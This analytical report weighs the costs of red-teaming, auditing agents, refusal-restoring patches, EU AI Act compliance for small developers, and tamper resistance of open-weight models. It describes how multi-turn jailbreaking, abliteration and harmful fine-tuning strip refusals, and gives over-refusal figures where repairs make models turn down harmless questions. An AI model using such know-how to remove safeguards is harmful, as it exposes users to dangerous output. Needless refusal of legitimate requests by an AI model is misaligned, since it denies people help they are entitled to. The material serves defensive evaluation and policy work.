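A benchmark sends each request in a fixed wording, without following up. Someone who wants a harmful answer will rephrase, invent a cover story and keep trying for twenty turns. Red-teamers imitate this, and their skill makes them expensive. At the rates testing firms charge, two people working for a week would cost between $8,000 and $24,000. Aona AI, a company that writes about AI red-teaming for potential customers, quotes 15,000 to 80,000 Australian dollars for two to four weeks' work. Aona is a weak source, but its figures are in line with the price of ordinary security testing. TrustedSec says companies with 100 to 1,000 employees typically pay $40,000 to $80,000 for that.

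AI agents now do much of this work at a small fraction of the price. Petri is a free tool that Anthropic has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. One model plays the user in a long conversation with the model being tested, and another grades the result. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a full run covers more than 170 scenarios of up to 30 turns each and takes a few hours and "a non-trivial API spend".

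A full run would cost between $170 and $500 at list prices, which is less than the $800 that one human tester costs for an eight-hour day at $100 an hour. This estimate assumes that each turn adds 1,000 tokens, half of them written by Claude Opus 4.7 playing the user, and that the same model grades the finished conversation. A 30-turn conversation then costs about $1 if the provider charges its reduced rate for text the model has already read, and about $3 if it doesn't. An agent that uses many tokens for reasoning would cost more.

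B would have to repeat such a run to trust small differences in score. Gautam and colleagues found that a single run of their agent-based audit typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while an average of nine runs came within 0.9 points. Their audit had only eight scenarios, so the score from one run of a much larger set should vary less.

It is less certain that agents can find what B needs to know. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an agent the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one, and asked it to judge whether someone had tampered with the model on purpose. With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of malicious fine-tunes while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. With only a standard benchmark, it caught 19.4%. Subtle damage from harmless data, which is B's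 problem, remained hard to assess. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which is now well behind the best models, so a repeat today would probably do better.

B can check its agent cheaply by first testing it on a model known to be unsafe, such as one of the uncensored versions of base models that people like D have already made. If the agent finds plenty of harmful behaviour there and little in the original model, then its failure to find any in B's assistant is some evidence that the assistant is safe. Gautam and colleagues validated their audit this way with "abliterated" models. With adequate judges, the audit scored the safe version above the abliterated one at least 89% of the time.

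Kaur uses invented figures to show how much evidence an attack can provide when it succeeds mainly against unsafe models. If a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, a single unsuccessful campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to a benchmark for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 requests. This advantage nearly vanishes if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models. A hundred probing questions from one tester, each building on the last, count as one trial rather than a hundred.

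B needs a doctor to review a health assistant's answers because neither a hacker nor an agent can settle some questions with authority, such as whether advice on stopping a medicine is dangerous. If a doctor charges $300 an hour, the top of the penetration-testing range, and spends five minutes on each answer, reviewing 300 answers costs $7,500. Hiring a second doctor to measure how often competent reviewers disagree doubles the cost.

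### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model could do if it didn't refuse, for instance whether it could give real help to someone attacking a computer network or making a weapon. Testers have to give the model long tasks and let it work as an agent, which costs far more than collecting short answers.

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists prices for agent tests. Most of these tests measure general ability rather than danger, but their methods are similar to those of danger tests. Running one model on GAIA, a set of research and web tasks, can cost from $7.80 to $2,829. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. Running nine agent benchmarks on nine models cost about $40,000, and repeating the runs eight times to get reliable figures would raise that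 to $320,000.

Researchers can cut the computing needed for ordinary benchmarks to a hundredth and still rank models in nearly the same order, but for agent tests the best methods reduce it only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimated that thorough and timely capability evaluation costs "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year". That rough estimate is for the most advanced models. An 8-billion-parameter model would be cheaper to run, but the expertise needed to design the tasks and interpret the results would cost about the same.

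Spending more on testing doesn't always help, either. Kaur compares two possible harm rates for a model, one double the other, and calculates that if both are below about one in 70,000 requests, even 100,000 harmless answers would not halve the odds that the model has the higher rate. Evidence about very rare and very serious harms therefore has to come from something other than testing more requests.

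B probably doesn't need this kind of evaluation. Ten thousand conversations about health are unlikely to teach a model how to build weapons, though they may make it more likely to reveal information it already contained. B most needs the base-model developer's account of what the model can do without its refusals. By contrast, a university lab that fine-tuned a model on virology data might have added a dangerous ability, and few such labs could afford to test for it.

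### What small fine-tuners can afford

A can afford a basic test. Running SORRY-Bench's 440 requests through both the original model and the fine-tuned one would generate 440,000 tokens, which takes about two and a half hours on a home graphics card that writes 50 tokens a second. The larger judge models that Gautam and colleagues found adequate won't fit on many home cards, but having Claude Opus 4.7 grade all 880 answers would cost $6.60. This test would catch a collapse in safety, but not a small decline. A would also need to spend an evening installing the software and reading some unpleasant answers. That is reasonable to ask of someone about to publish a model, unless the rule also demands a report from a doctor or a red team.

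C, the university lab, can do the same and more, but will find it harder to repeat the test once the student has left.

Monthly benchmark tests, a monthly run of an auditing agent and one review by a doctor would cost B between $23,000 and $28,000 in the first year, before any legal paperwork. That is about a quarter of a full-time penetration tester's average pay. A company selling health advice to 50,000 people should be able to afford this, and free software already does much of the technical work. Hiring a human red team as well could double the cost, which might be sensible before a major launch but would be hard to justify every month. None of the three can afford a full dangerous-capability testing programme.

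## What does it cost to restore safety after fine-tuning?

Suppose B's test shows that the new health assistant answers 45 of 100 harmful requests, while the original model answered 6. B has to restore the lost refusals without undoing what the model learned about health. The computing for most such repairs costs less than the test that revealed the problem. Avoiding over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless questions because they sound dangerous, is harder. Over-refusal is also a safety problem, because a worried parent may need the health assistant to explain what an overdose looks like.

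### Adding safety examples

The cheapest repair is to add some harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, to the fine-tuning data, so that training also pushes the model to keep refusing. Free datasets of such examples exist, and anyone who can edit a data file can add them. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reported that this reduced harmful answers without hurting general ability, but that too many safety examples made models refuse harmless requests.

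Adding very few safety examples does almost nothing to restore safety. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 on about 50,000 Alpaca examples plus ten safety examples. The model still failed to refuse 80% of harmful requests, compared with 86.7% without the safety examples.

B can also use the examples in a short extra round of training after the main run. Guo and colleagues found that ten examples reduced harmful answers to zero in models fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, and that 50 did the same in models fine-tuned on 5,000. Training an 8-billion-parameter model for five passes over 50 examples of 500 tokens each would take about 30 seconds on a data-centre chip and cost two cents. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports success with a single example, though choosing the right example takes more skill than training on it.

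The repaired models whose scores Guo and colleagues report had all received extra safety training before the fine-tuning, so an ordinary model may need more examples to restore its safety. BoolQ scores also fell after repair, by 10.6 points in one Llama model and 13.0 in one Qwen model, both fully fine-tuned. In the LoRA versions, no score fell by more than 0.7 points.

Guo and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, which depends heavily on what the safety examples contain. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous. With 256 plain refusals as safety data, the model answered 48% of these questions, and with 2,048 it answered 16%. With 256 to 1,024 examples that gave reasons instead of stock refusal phrases, it answered 71% to 75% and complied with no more than 6% of harmful requests.

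Adding harmless prompts to the safety data also helps. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), mixing in one harmless prompt for each harmful one cut an 8-billion-parameter model's refusals of plain harmless prompts from 32–36% to 14–17%, but raised successful attacks from 2–3% to 5–8%. The harmless prompts have to resemble the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a model whose refusals on one harmless benchmark rose from 10% to 67% when the harmless data was generic Alpaca text. The quality of the safety data matters too. In *DataRx* (2026), adding more of one popular safety dataset made models less safe.

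B would therefore benefit from writing some of its own examples in pairs. One pair might be a request for help with poisoning someone, answered with a reasoned refusal, and a parent's question about accidental poisoning, answered properly. Writing a hundred pairs at ten minutes each would cost about $1,700 in staff time, at the $100 an hour used for B's testing budget. Having a doctor check the answers would cost extra.

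### Limiting where the weights can move

Safe LoRA needs no safety examples. It relies on the fact that many developers publish two versions of a model, one from before the training that teaches it to follow instructions and refuse, and one from after. Subtracting one from the other, table by table, gives

V = W<sub>after</sub> − W<sub>before</sub>

V is a rough record of the directions in which that training moved the weights. It also contains whatever else the training taught, such as politeness. The fine-tuner then takes the LoRA update, BA, and computes

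VV<sup>T</sup>BA / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. This is a quick approximation to the part of the update that lies along V's directions. If it points in much the same direction as BA, the update stays as it is. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, the approximation replaces BA in that layer. Computing the matrix VV<sup>T</sup>/‖V‖ takes about nine thousandths of a second on an H100, so the cost is mostly the time needed to install the code and choose a threshold.

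Llama-2 fine-tuned on Alpaca failed to refuse 86.7% of harmful requests. Hsu and colleagues cut that to 6.7%, and the model's score for general chat quality rose slightly. They counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a failure, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. GPT-4's average rating of the harm, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 2.25 to 1.09.

Newer models seem to benefit less. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on school maths problems with LoRA and compared ways to restore safety. Their method finds suspect layers much as Safe LoRA does, but blends them with layers from a second LoRA add-on trained only on safety examples. The table shows maths accuracy and the share of one benchmark's harmful requests that drew unsafe answers.

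| Model or repair | Llama-3.1-8B: maths | Llama-3.1-8B: unsafe | Qwen-2.5-7B: maths | Qwen-2.5-7B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8% | 11.3% | 54.6% | 14.2% |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 78.2% | 28.3% | 77.0% | 22.1% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 77.4% | 12.5% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 77.9% | 15.1% | 78.1% | 19.4% |
| RESTA | 74.2% | 11.9% | 56.3% | 18.3% |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5% | 8.8% | 78.4% | 10.1% |

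SafeMERGE reports that its own method works best, as one would expect from the paper introducing it. Self-interest doesn't explain why the second-best method, mixing in safety examples, did better than Safe LoRA on both models. SafeMERGE is also inexpensive, because the safety add-on needs at most 2,500 public examples and serves many tasks, and the blending runs on an ordinary processor. The comparison doesn't measure over-refusal, which matters more for a health assistant than for a maths tutor.

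### Adding a ready-made patch

RESTA, which did so badly on Qwen's maths, is a patch that can be made once and added to many fine-tuned models. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) made a deliberately unsafe copy of Llama-2 and subtracted its weights from the original's. They then added half of this difference to versions of Llama-2 fine-tuned for coding, maths and three languages. Average harmfulness fell from 18.6% to 5.1% for LoRA models and from 9.2% to 1.5% for fully fine-tuned ones. Adding the patch takes almost no computing or skill, but the Qwen result shows that it can remove most of the improvement from fine-tuning.

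SafetyLock adds a safety signal to the model's internal activity whenever the model runs, without changing its weights. As with a guard model, B could run this on its own servers, but A's users could leave it out.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, offer a patch that A could build into the published file. They run about 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts through the original safe model, without generating any answers, and record its internal activity at the end of each prompt. In each layer, they subtract the harmless average from the harmful one and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction v. The patch then changes certain weight tables in that layer by

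ΔW = λvv<sup>T</sup>W

With λ = 0.2, the part of the table's output that lies along v becomes 20% stronger, and the rest stays the same. Since the refusal signal often survives fine-tuning, strengthening a related signal is a plausible remedy. For models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, making the patch takes one or two minutes on a single V100, an old data-centre chip. The patch is a small file in the same format as a LoRA add-on, so users can attach or remove it without training.

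### How the patch performed on public models

Most studies of repair use models that the researchers damaged themselves. Han and Takahashi instead used 14 public checkpoints, nine from the Llama-3.2-1B family and five from the Qwen3-1.7B family, including the original model in each. The derivatives included coding assistants, function-calling tools and some deliberately unsafe models. They also tested the patch on smaller groups of models with 8 and 27 billion parameters. Their 15 benchmarks contain 12,538 prompts and cover safety, cyber misuse, over-refusal and general ability. Each benchmark is scored from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

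The table shows average changes in points. A fall in the over-refusal score means that models refused more harmless requests.

| Derivatives | Safety change from fine-tuning | Patch: safety | Patch: cyber misuse | Patch: over-refusal | Patch: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of Llama-3.2-1B | −4.9 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 of Qwen3-1.7B | +0.7 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| 4 of Llama-3.1-8B | +1.4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
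| 4 of Qwen3.5-27B | −2.3 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

In the small Llama group, the patch more than made up for the average loss of safety. But one of the eight "derivatives" in that average is the model as it was before Meta taught it to follow instructions, and without it the average loss is about 3.1 points. Another derivative, trained on a content-safety dataset, lost 14.2 points, while one whose model card has no safety note gained 6.2, so buyers can't rely on model cards here. Every model ran with a standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which may have hidden some of the damage.

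The small Qwen derivatives had not become less safe on average, but their over-refusal score had dropped by 20.1 points, and a patch that strengthens refusals is the wrong fix for that. The version of the patch in the table made over-refusal only slightly worse. Another way of calculating v raised the cyber score by 26.8 points but lowered the over-refusal score by 21.8 and general ability by 12.8. At 27 billion parameters, even the milder version had a clear drawback, and the average of the four scores fell slightly.

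Han and Takahashi also tested rival patches on the small Llama derivatives. SafetyLock raised safety by 5.8 points but cut the over-refusal score by 13.8 and general ability by 6.2. RESTA raised safety by 5.9 and slightly reduced over-refusal, so it matched the new patch on the four-score average. RESTA did far less damage here than in the maths comparison, although the original Llama-3.2-1B scored only 16.9 for general ability, so its score could not fall far.

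The exact figures are uncertain. Three judge models labelled the answers, but all three agreed on only 22.4%, and using a single judge could turn an average safety gain into a loss. The authors therefore treat the figures as evidence of the direction of the effect, not its size. They also chose well-documented models rather than a random sample, and took the prompts for making the patch from the same benchmarks as the test prompts. They don't claim that the patch withstands deliberate attacks by users who adapt their prompts to the patched model or by anyone who can edit its weights.

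### Who should make the patch?

A patch of this kind needs to be built only once per base model, however many derivatives use it. Han and Takahashi found 1,253 derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B on Hugging Face in January 2026. If the maker of each derivative spent an eight-hour day building a separate patch at $100 an hour, the total cost would be about $1 million, compared with $800 for one shared patch.

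The base-model developer is an obvious candidate to make a safety patch, since it has the safety data and every version of the weights. *TRACE* (2026) describes a patch that a provider would make in advance. The provider repeatedly simulates customers' fine-tuning, including some on harmful data, and trains the patch to restore refusals at each stage of the damage. A university or a model hub could also make Han and Takahashi's patch, because making it requires only the open weights and some prompts.

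Someone could reverse a shared patch to weaken refusals. Han and Takahashi plan a staged release with a review for misuse. But people like D can already remove refusals by abliteration, so tight restrictions would probably hinder A more than D.

A fine-tuner who uses a shared patch still has to test the model. Three of the eight small Llama derivatives had a lower average across the four scores with the patch than without it. When Han and Takahashi remade the patch for one of the three, using Alpaca prompts as the harmless set, it raised the average by 0.5 points instead of lowering it by 1.8. Each fine-tuner can check their own model for such problems, but the maker of a shared patch can't check every derivative.

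### Repeating the safety training

The most expensive option is full realignment, which repeats a large round of safety training on the fine-tuned model. Guo and colleagues did safety training on this scale, though before fine-tuning rather than after. They trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B for five passes over 10,000 harmful requests with refusals written by GPT-4o. The model's rate of harmful answers fell from 6.2% to zero, but its MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 63.1% and its ARC-Easy score from 82.2% to 72.5%. Qwen2.5-7B lost only half a point on MMLU. Since 2,048 plain refusals were enough to make a model refuse most of XSTest's harmless questions, 10,000 could easily make B's assistant useless.

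Computing is still a small part of the cost. At 500 tokens per example, the training would take under two hours on a rented chip and cost about $5. Having Claude Opus 4.7 write 10,000 short refusals would cost around $30. But if someone at B spent one minute checking each example, the checking would take 167 hours and cost $16,700, more than B's first year of monthly benchmark tests. B would also need somebody who can tell when the training is going wrong. A could not run this training at home, because training all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model takes far more memory than a home graphics card has.

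LoRA would ease the memory problem. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA also interferes less with general ability, because the safety changes overlap less with the directions the model already uses.

Even an expensive repair may not last through the next round of fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues also tried safety training Llama by preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, but fine-tuning it on 100 Alpaca examples still raised its rate of harmful answers from zero to 67.0%. B retrains every month and would have to repair the model each time, so it makes sense to try 50 good examples first and consider full realignment only if serious failures remain in testing.

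## Do compliance costs weigh more on small developers?

B can afford to test and repair its health assistant. A legal duty to do so adds the costs of finding out what the law requires, keeping records and proving to someone else that B has complied. Much of that work takes about as long at a company of five people as at one of five thousand.

### Fixed and variable costs

A fixed cost is the same whatever the size of the firm, while a variable cost grows with it. Writing a procedure for handling complaints is mostly a fixed cost, and answering the complaints is a variable one. If a firm with revenue R pays a fixed cost F plus a fraction v of its revenue, compliance takes up this share of revenue:

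F/R + v

Suppose each of B's 50,000 users pays €10 a year, so its annual revenue is €500,000. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated that a quality management system, a set of written procedures for building and checking a product, costs €71,400 a year to maintain. If complaints cost another 1% of revenue, B spends 15.3% of its revenue on compliance, while a company with the same system and revenue of €500 million spends 1.01%.

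The same problem arises with staff time. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo for policymakers, estimated what a draft of the European Union's AI Act would cost developers of the most advanced models. It assumed that each model would need five full-time staff for three months. A large developer could easily spare five people, but B would have to stop all other work for those three months.

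Some duties are much lighter. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that entering an AI system in an EU database takes at most 2.5 hours and costs €100. It also notes that training staff to understand AI costs larger companies more because they have more people to train.

Small firms often struggle to work out which rules apply. The German AI Association (KIBV, 2026) describes a small legal-technology company facing about a thousand relevant pages. At three minutes a page, reading them once takes 50 hours, or €5,000 of staff time at €100 an hour. KIBV lobbies for simpler rules and presumably picked a striking case. But when the Commission asked a panel of small and medium-sized firms about the AI Act, 30% named uncertainty about its scope and rules as a difficulty, while only 12% named a lack of resources. The interviews in *Simplifying European AI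 Regulation* (2025) suggest that the overlap between the Act and other EU laws causes more trouble than the Act itself.

### What the AI Act might cost

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that make important decisions in hiring, education or health care. The Commission paid for the study by Renda and colleagues, from the think tank CEPS and two consultancies, to estimate the cost of these rules before it proposed the law.

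For an average AI product, assumed to cost €170,000 to develop, the estimated annual cost of meeting five requirements is €29,277, or 17% of the development cost. The largest items are €10,733 for robustness and accuracy and €7,764 for human oversight. Certification would add €16,800 to €23,000. A firm without a quality management system would also pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, though it could spread most of this cost across several products.

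Fine-tuning can cost far less than €170,000. In B's earlier budget, three weeks of data preparation cost $12,000, so certification alone could cost more than that. Renda and colleagues also left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, which depend on a firm's in-house expertise. B has no lawyer, so it would probably pay more than they estimated.

The Commission's impact assessment put the cost much lower, at up to about €10,000 for a company that already follows standard business practice, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left out the cost of a quality management system because most companies making AI systems already had one, and said that including it would be "misleading". Leaving it out may be fair for an established manufacturer of medical devices, but a five-person startup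 is much less likely to have such a system.

Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, gave the best-known estimate on the other side. It also claimed that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had misused its study. The €31 billion seemed to come from applying the 17% to all AI spending, although the study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk and that many firms already met some of the law's requirements. CEPS's reply convincingly answers the €31 billion estimate, but CEPS accepted that the cost of a new quality management system matters, especially for small firms.

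The origin of the €400,000 figure is unclear. CEPS guessed that Mueller had added together €330,000 for setting up a quality management system and €71,400 for maintaining it for a year. An EU official told Tech Monitor that the figure was one expert's maximum estimate for medical-device companies with 100 employees that were starting from scratch. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, then described the cost as "at least" €400,000.

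Mueller and Voss both calculated that €400,000 would take 40% of the profits of a business with a turnover of €10 million. Voss called €10 million the average turnover of a small or medium-sized firm, but it is the upper limit for a "small" business in the definition that Tech Monitor gives. The Commission says 94% of the EU's small and medium-sized firms are microenterprises, the smallest class. Even if €400,000 is too high, the comparison with a €10 million business understates the burden on a firm like B, where that amount would equal 80% of revenue.

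Industry groups now quote higher sums. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) puts initial costs at up to €319,000 and later costs at up to €150,000 a year, and says that certification and staff bring the initial cost to €600,000. The notes to *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article by DIGITALEUROPE's director, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), break the €600,000 down into €300,000 of annual operating costs, €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel, so at least half of this "initial" cost recurs every year.

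A press article, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), gives a lower range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system. Mills attributes this estimate to the Commission without naming a document, and says it covers the extra cost for systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules. If so, the estimate leaves out the expense that would hurt B most.

The table compares these estimates with the revenue of B and of the large company.

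| What the estimate covers | Amount | Share of €500,000 | Share of €500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with standard practices, including any verification | €10,000–17,500 | 2–3.5% | below 0.01% |
| Five requirements for one product | €29,277 | 5.9% | below 0.01% |
| Setting up a quality management system | €193,000–330,000 | 39–66% | 0.04–0.07% |
| Industry's higher figure | €600,000 | 120% | 0.12% |

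All of these are forecasts. The Commission said in November 2025 that there were "no reliable calculations" of what the Act costs businesses, because most of it did not yet apply. An amendment has since moved the high-risk deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028 (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

The final cost depends partly on technical standards, which explain in detail how firms can comply. These standards were late. In a Commission survey of 44 companies preparing for the Act, 20% of those who answered expected costs to be at least 80% higher without standards. The sample was small, the companies had volunteered, and nearly half were large. A firm with no lawyers would probably find a vague rule even harder to follow.

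Nagrath (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that large American companies will bear a disproportionate share of the Act's costs because they supply most of Europe's general-purpose models and many of its high-risk systems. Nagrath also objects that the maximum fines rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Large suppliers could well pay most of the total while small firms pay a larger share of their income.

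### What happened under earlier laws

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after that date. Relative to American companies, EU companies had 17.6% fewer deals a week and raised 39.6% less per deal on average. The study covered only the first few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. The comparison may also reflect other differences between the two economies.

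Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Their economic model implies that, in the long run, users lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps. That estimate does not include the value of better privacy, and some apps that left may have depended on collecting data that their users would rather have kept private.

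Market concentration among suppliers of web technology also rose, at least for a while. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, used by more than 27,000 websites. One week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so concentration rose by 17%, which mainly benefited Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers.

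These studies are good evidence that a new rule can hurt small firms, but weaker evidence that fixed costs are the reason. The GDPR restricted what firms could do with personal data, and that would have hurt some of them even if compliance had required no paperwork. Websites may also have dropped small suppliers because they trusted large ones more to follow the law. If so, B could lose customers to a larger rival even if it complied fully.

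The EU's rules on medical devices are closer to the AI Act, because both are product-safety laws. The European Commission's *Cost savings* (2025) says that the device rules raised safety standards but also led to high costs for small firms, slower certification and a smaller choice of devices. About 90% of Europe's 38,000 device manufacturers are small or medium-sized. The Commission has proposed cutting certification fees by 50% for microenterprises and 25% for small firms. Much of its evidence on costs came from the industry, and companies and business associations sent 61% of the responses to its call for evidence. But the Commission wrote these rules, which makes its admission that they cost small firms too much somewhat more credible.

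### The case for making small firms pay

The AI Act estimates above all leave out the harm that the rules might prevent. B's first year of testing, at $23,000 to $28,000, comes to about 50 cents per user. If it prevented one injury a year that would have cost $30,000 in hospital bills and lost work, the savings would exceed the cost of the tests. Those savings would go to patients, insurers and employers, while B would pay for the tests. B therefore has too little reason to test unless the law requires it or makes B pay for injuries. If B can stay in business only by skipping the tests, its users are in effect subsidising it.

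Headcount is also a poor measure of danger. B is a tiny company, but some of its many users may act on its advice about medicines. One person with a rented chip can make an uncensored model like the popular version of Qwen3.8-27B mentioned earlier. Exempting every small developer would free both from the duties, but not a company with 5,000 employees that fine-tunes a model to sort its own invoices.

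Supporters of regulation also argue that rules can increase demand by giving customers a reason to trust a product. Mills reports that corporate buyers now consider whether a supplier complies with the AI Act, and suggests that early compliance can help win contracts. Compliance could help B more than it helps a famous competitor, since B has no reputation. But Mills gives no sales figures, and the app study offers little support, because its model implies that total app use fell by about a third. A certificate is also less useful to B if it costs more than the contract is worth.

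These are good reasons to make B test its assistant, but weaker reasons to make B maintain a full quality management system, unless the system prevents enough additional harm to justify €71,400 a year. Nobody has measured how much additional harm such a system prevents for a fine-tuned model.

### When the model is free

Most of this evidence concerns businesses. A, the hobbyist who publishes a storytelling model, has no revenue, so A's burden can't be measured as a share of revenue. Compliance takes up A's spare time, and A can avoid the whole burden by not publishing.

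The AI Act estimates are a poor guide to A's costs because they describe commercial products with sensitive uses. Even for businesses, Renda and colleagues warn that the cost of building on someone else's AI system depends on whether that system is already certified and how much further training it needs. A might tolerate a 2.5-hour registration and an evening of testing if someone explained in plain language what to do, but would not tolerate a thousand pages of law.

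The costs of a duty that applies to each model separately could still add up. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a carmaker whose employees build 300 small AI apps a week, and fears that the AI Act could treat each one as a new model that needs its own documents. If each cost €100, the Commission's estimate for a simple registration, the carmaker would pay €30,000 a week. A hobbyist who uploads a new LoRA add-on every weekend would have the same problem on a smaller scale, and could spend a good part of each weekend filling in forms.

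The app study is the most relevant to A because individuals and tiny teams make many apps and give them away. It suggests that a burdensome rule could discourage many people from publishing. But many apps earn money from advertising, and the GDPR threatened that income, whereas a duty to test a free model would take only time. The duty could therefore discourage hobbyists less than the GDPR discouraged app developers, or more, because hobbyists have no income to protect by complying.

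Most models on Hugging Face get very few downloads, so if hobbyists stopped publishing, the public might not miss most of their models. But a few uploads become popular, and it is hard to predict which. If a rule drove away half of the uploaders, the public would probably lose some models that many people would have used.

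## Can base-model developers make safety survive fine-tuning?

Every fine-tuner who starts from the same base model has to check for the same kind of damage to its safeguards. If the developer could release a model whose safeguards didn't break so easily, much of that checking would be unnecessary. As *Antibody* (2026) points out, the developer hardens the model only once, before anyone fine-tunes it.

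Tamper resistance is the degree to which safeguards survive later changes to the weights, whether accidental or deliberate. Developers have two main ways to increase it. They can train the model so that its refusals are harder to remove, or they can leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model can provide less of it if it stops refusing.

### Training refusals to withstand change

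Ordinary safety training takes no account of what a model will do after somebody else has trained it. A defence called TAR tries to fix this by rehearsing the tampering. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model, trains the copy briefly on harmful examples, and measures how well it has learned them. The developer then adjusts the original so that the next copy will learn less. In simplified form, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

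L<sub>useful</sub>(θ) − λL<sub>harmful</sub>(θ′)

The first term is the model's error on ordinary tasks. The second is its error on harmful examples, measured at θ′, the weights after the rehearsed tampering. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the second error up, and λ sets how much weight this gets relative to usefulness.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes another defence, circuit breaking, which trains a model to change its internal activity on harmful text. The training turns that activity at right angles to its original direction, to scramble whatever the model was computing, while keeping the activity on harmless text roughly the same.

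Inventors of such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed independent tests in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and found that the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps. Defences that withstood repeated training tended to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency. One likely reason for the gap between inventors' and testers' results is that each defence is trained against a narrow range of tampering, and testers can try other methods. More recent tests in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also suggest that these defences are weaker than their inventors report.

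A step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a small batch of examples. If A's software uses 16 dialogues per step, three passes over 10,000 dialogues take about 1,900 steps. A's dialogues are harmless, so each step should do less damage than a step of deliberate tampering, but even a hobbyist's ordinary run is several times longer than several hundred steps. A much stronger defence would not cost an attacker much to overcome either. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

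### How 21 models fared

Defences are hard to compare because their inventors used different tests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. The models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened. Two of the nine imitate an ordinary fine-tuner training on harmless data. Six train the model on various forms of harmful material, and one alters the model's internal activity while it runs.

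For each model and each kind of tampering, the researchers tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They discarded any result in which the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style benchmark, fell by more than 10% of its original value. Without that limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the exam, down from the original model's 59%. A model that damaged may agree to every request, but it probably can't help anyone much.

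Every model, including the five hardened ones, had a worst-case score above 0.74. TAR lowered Llama's worst-case score by 0.12, but the hardened model scored only about 18% on the exam before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and part came from failing to answer in the requested format.

Larger models were no safer in a smaller trial. With just 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

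Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences themselves, using the inventors' recommended settings. None resisted all the tampering while keeping the model useful. Two cut the Llama models' exam scores to between 7% and 9%, slightly worse than guessing on a test with up to ten choices per question. These models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness after malicious tampering.

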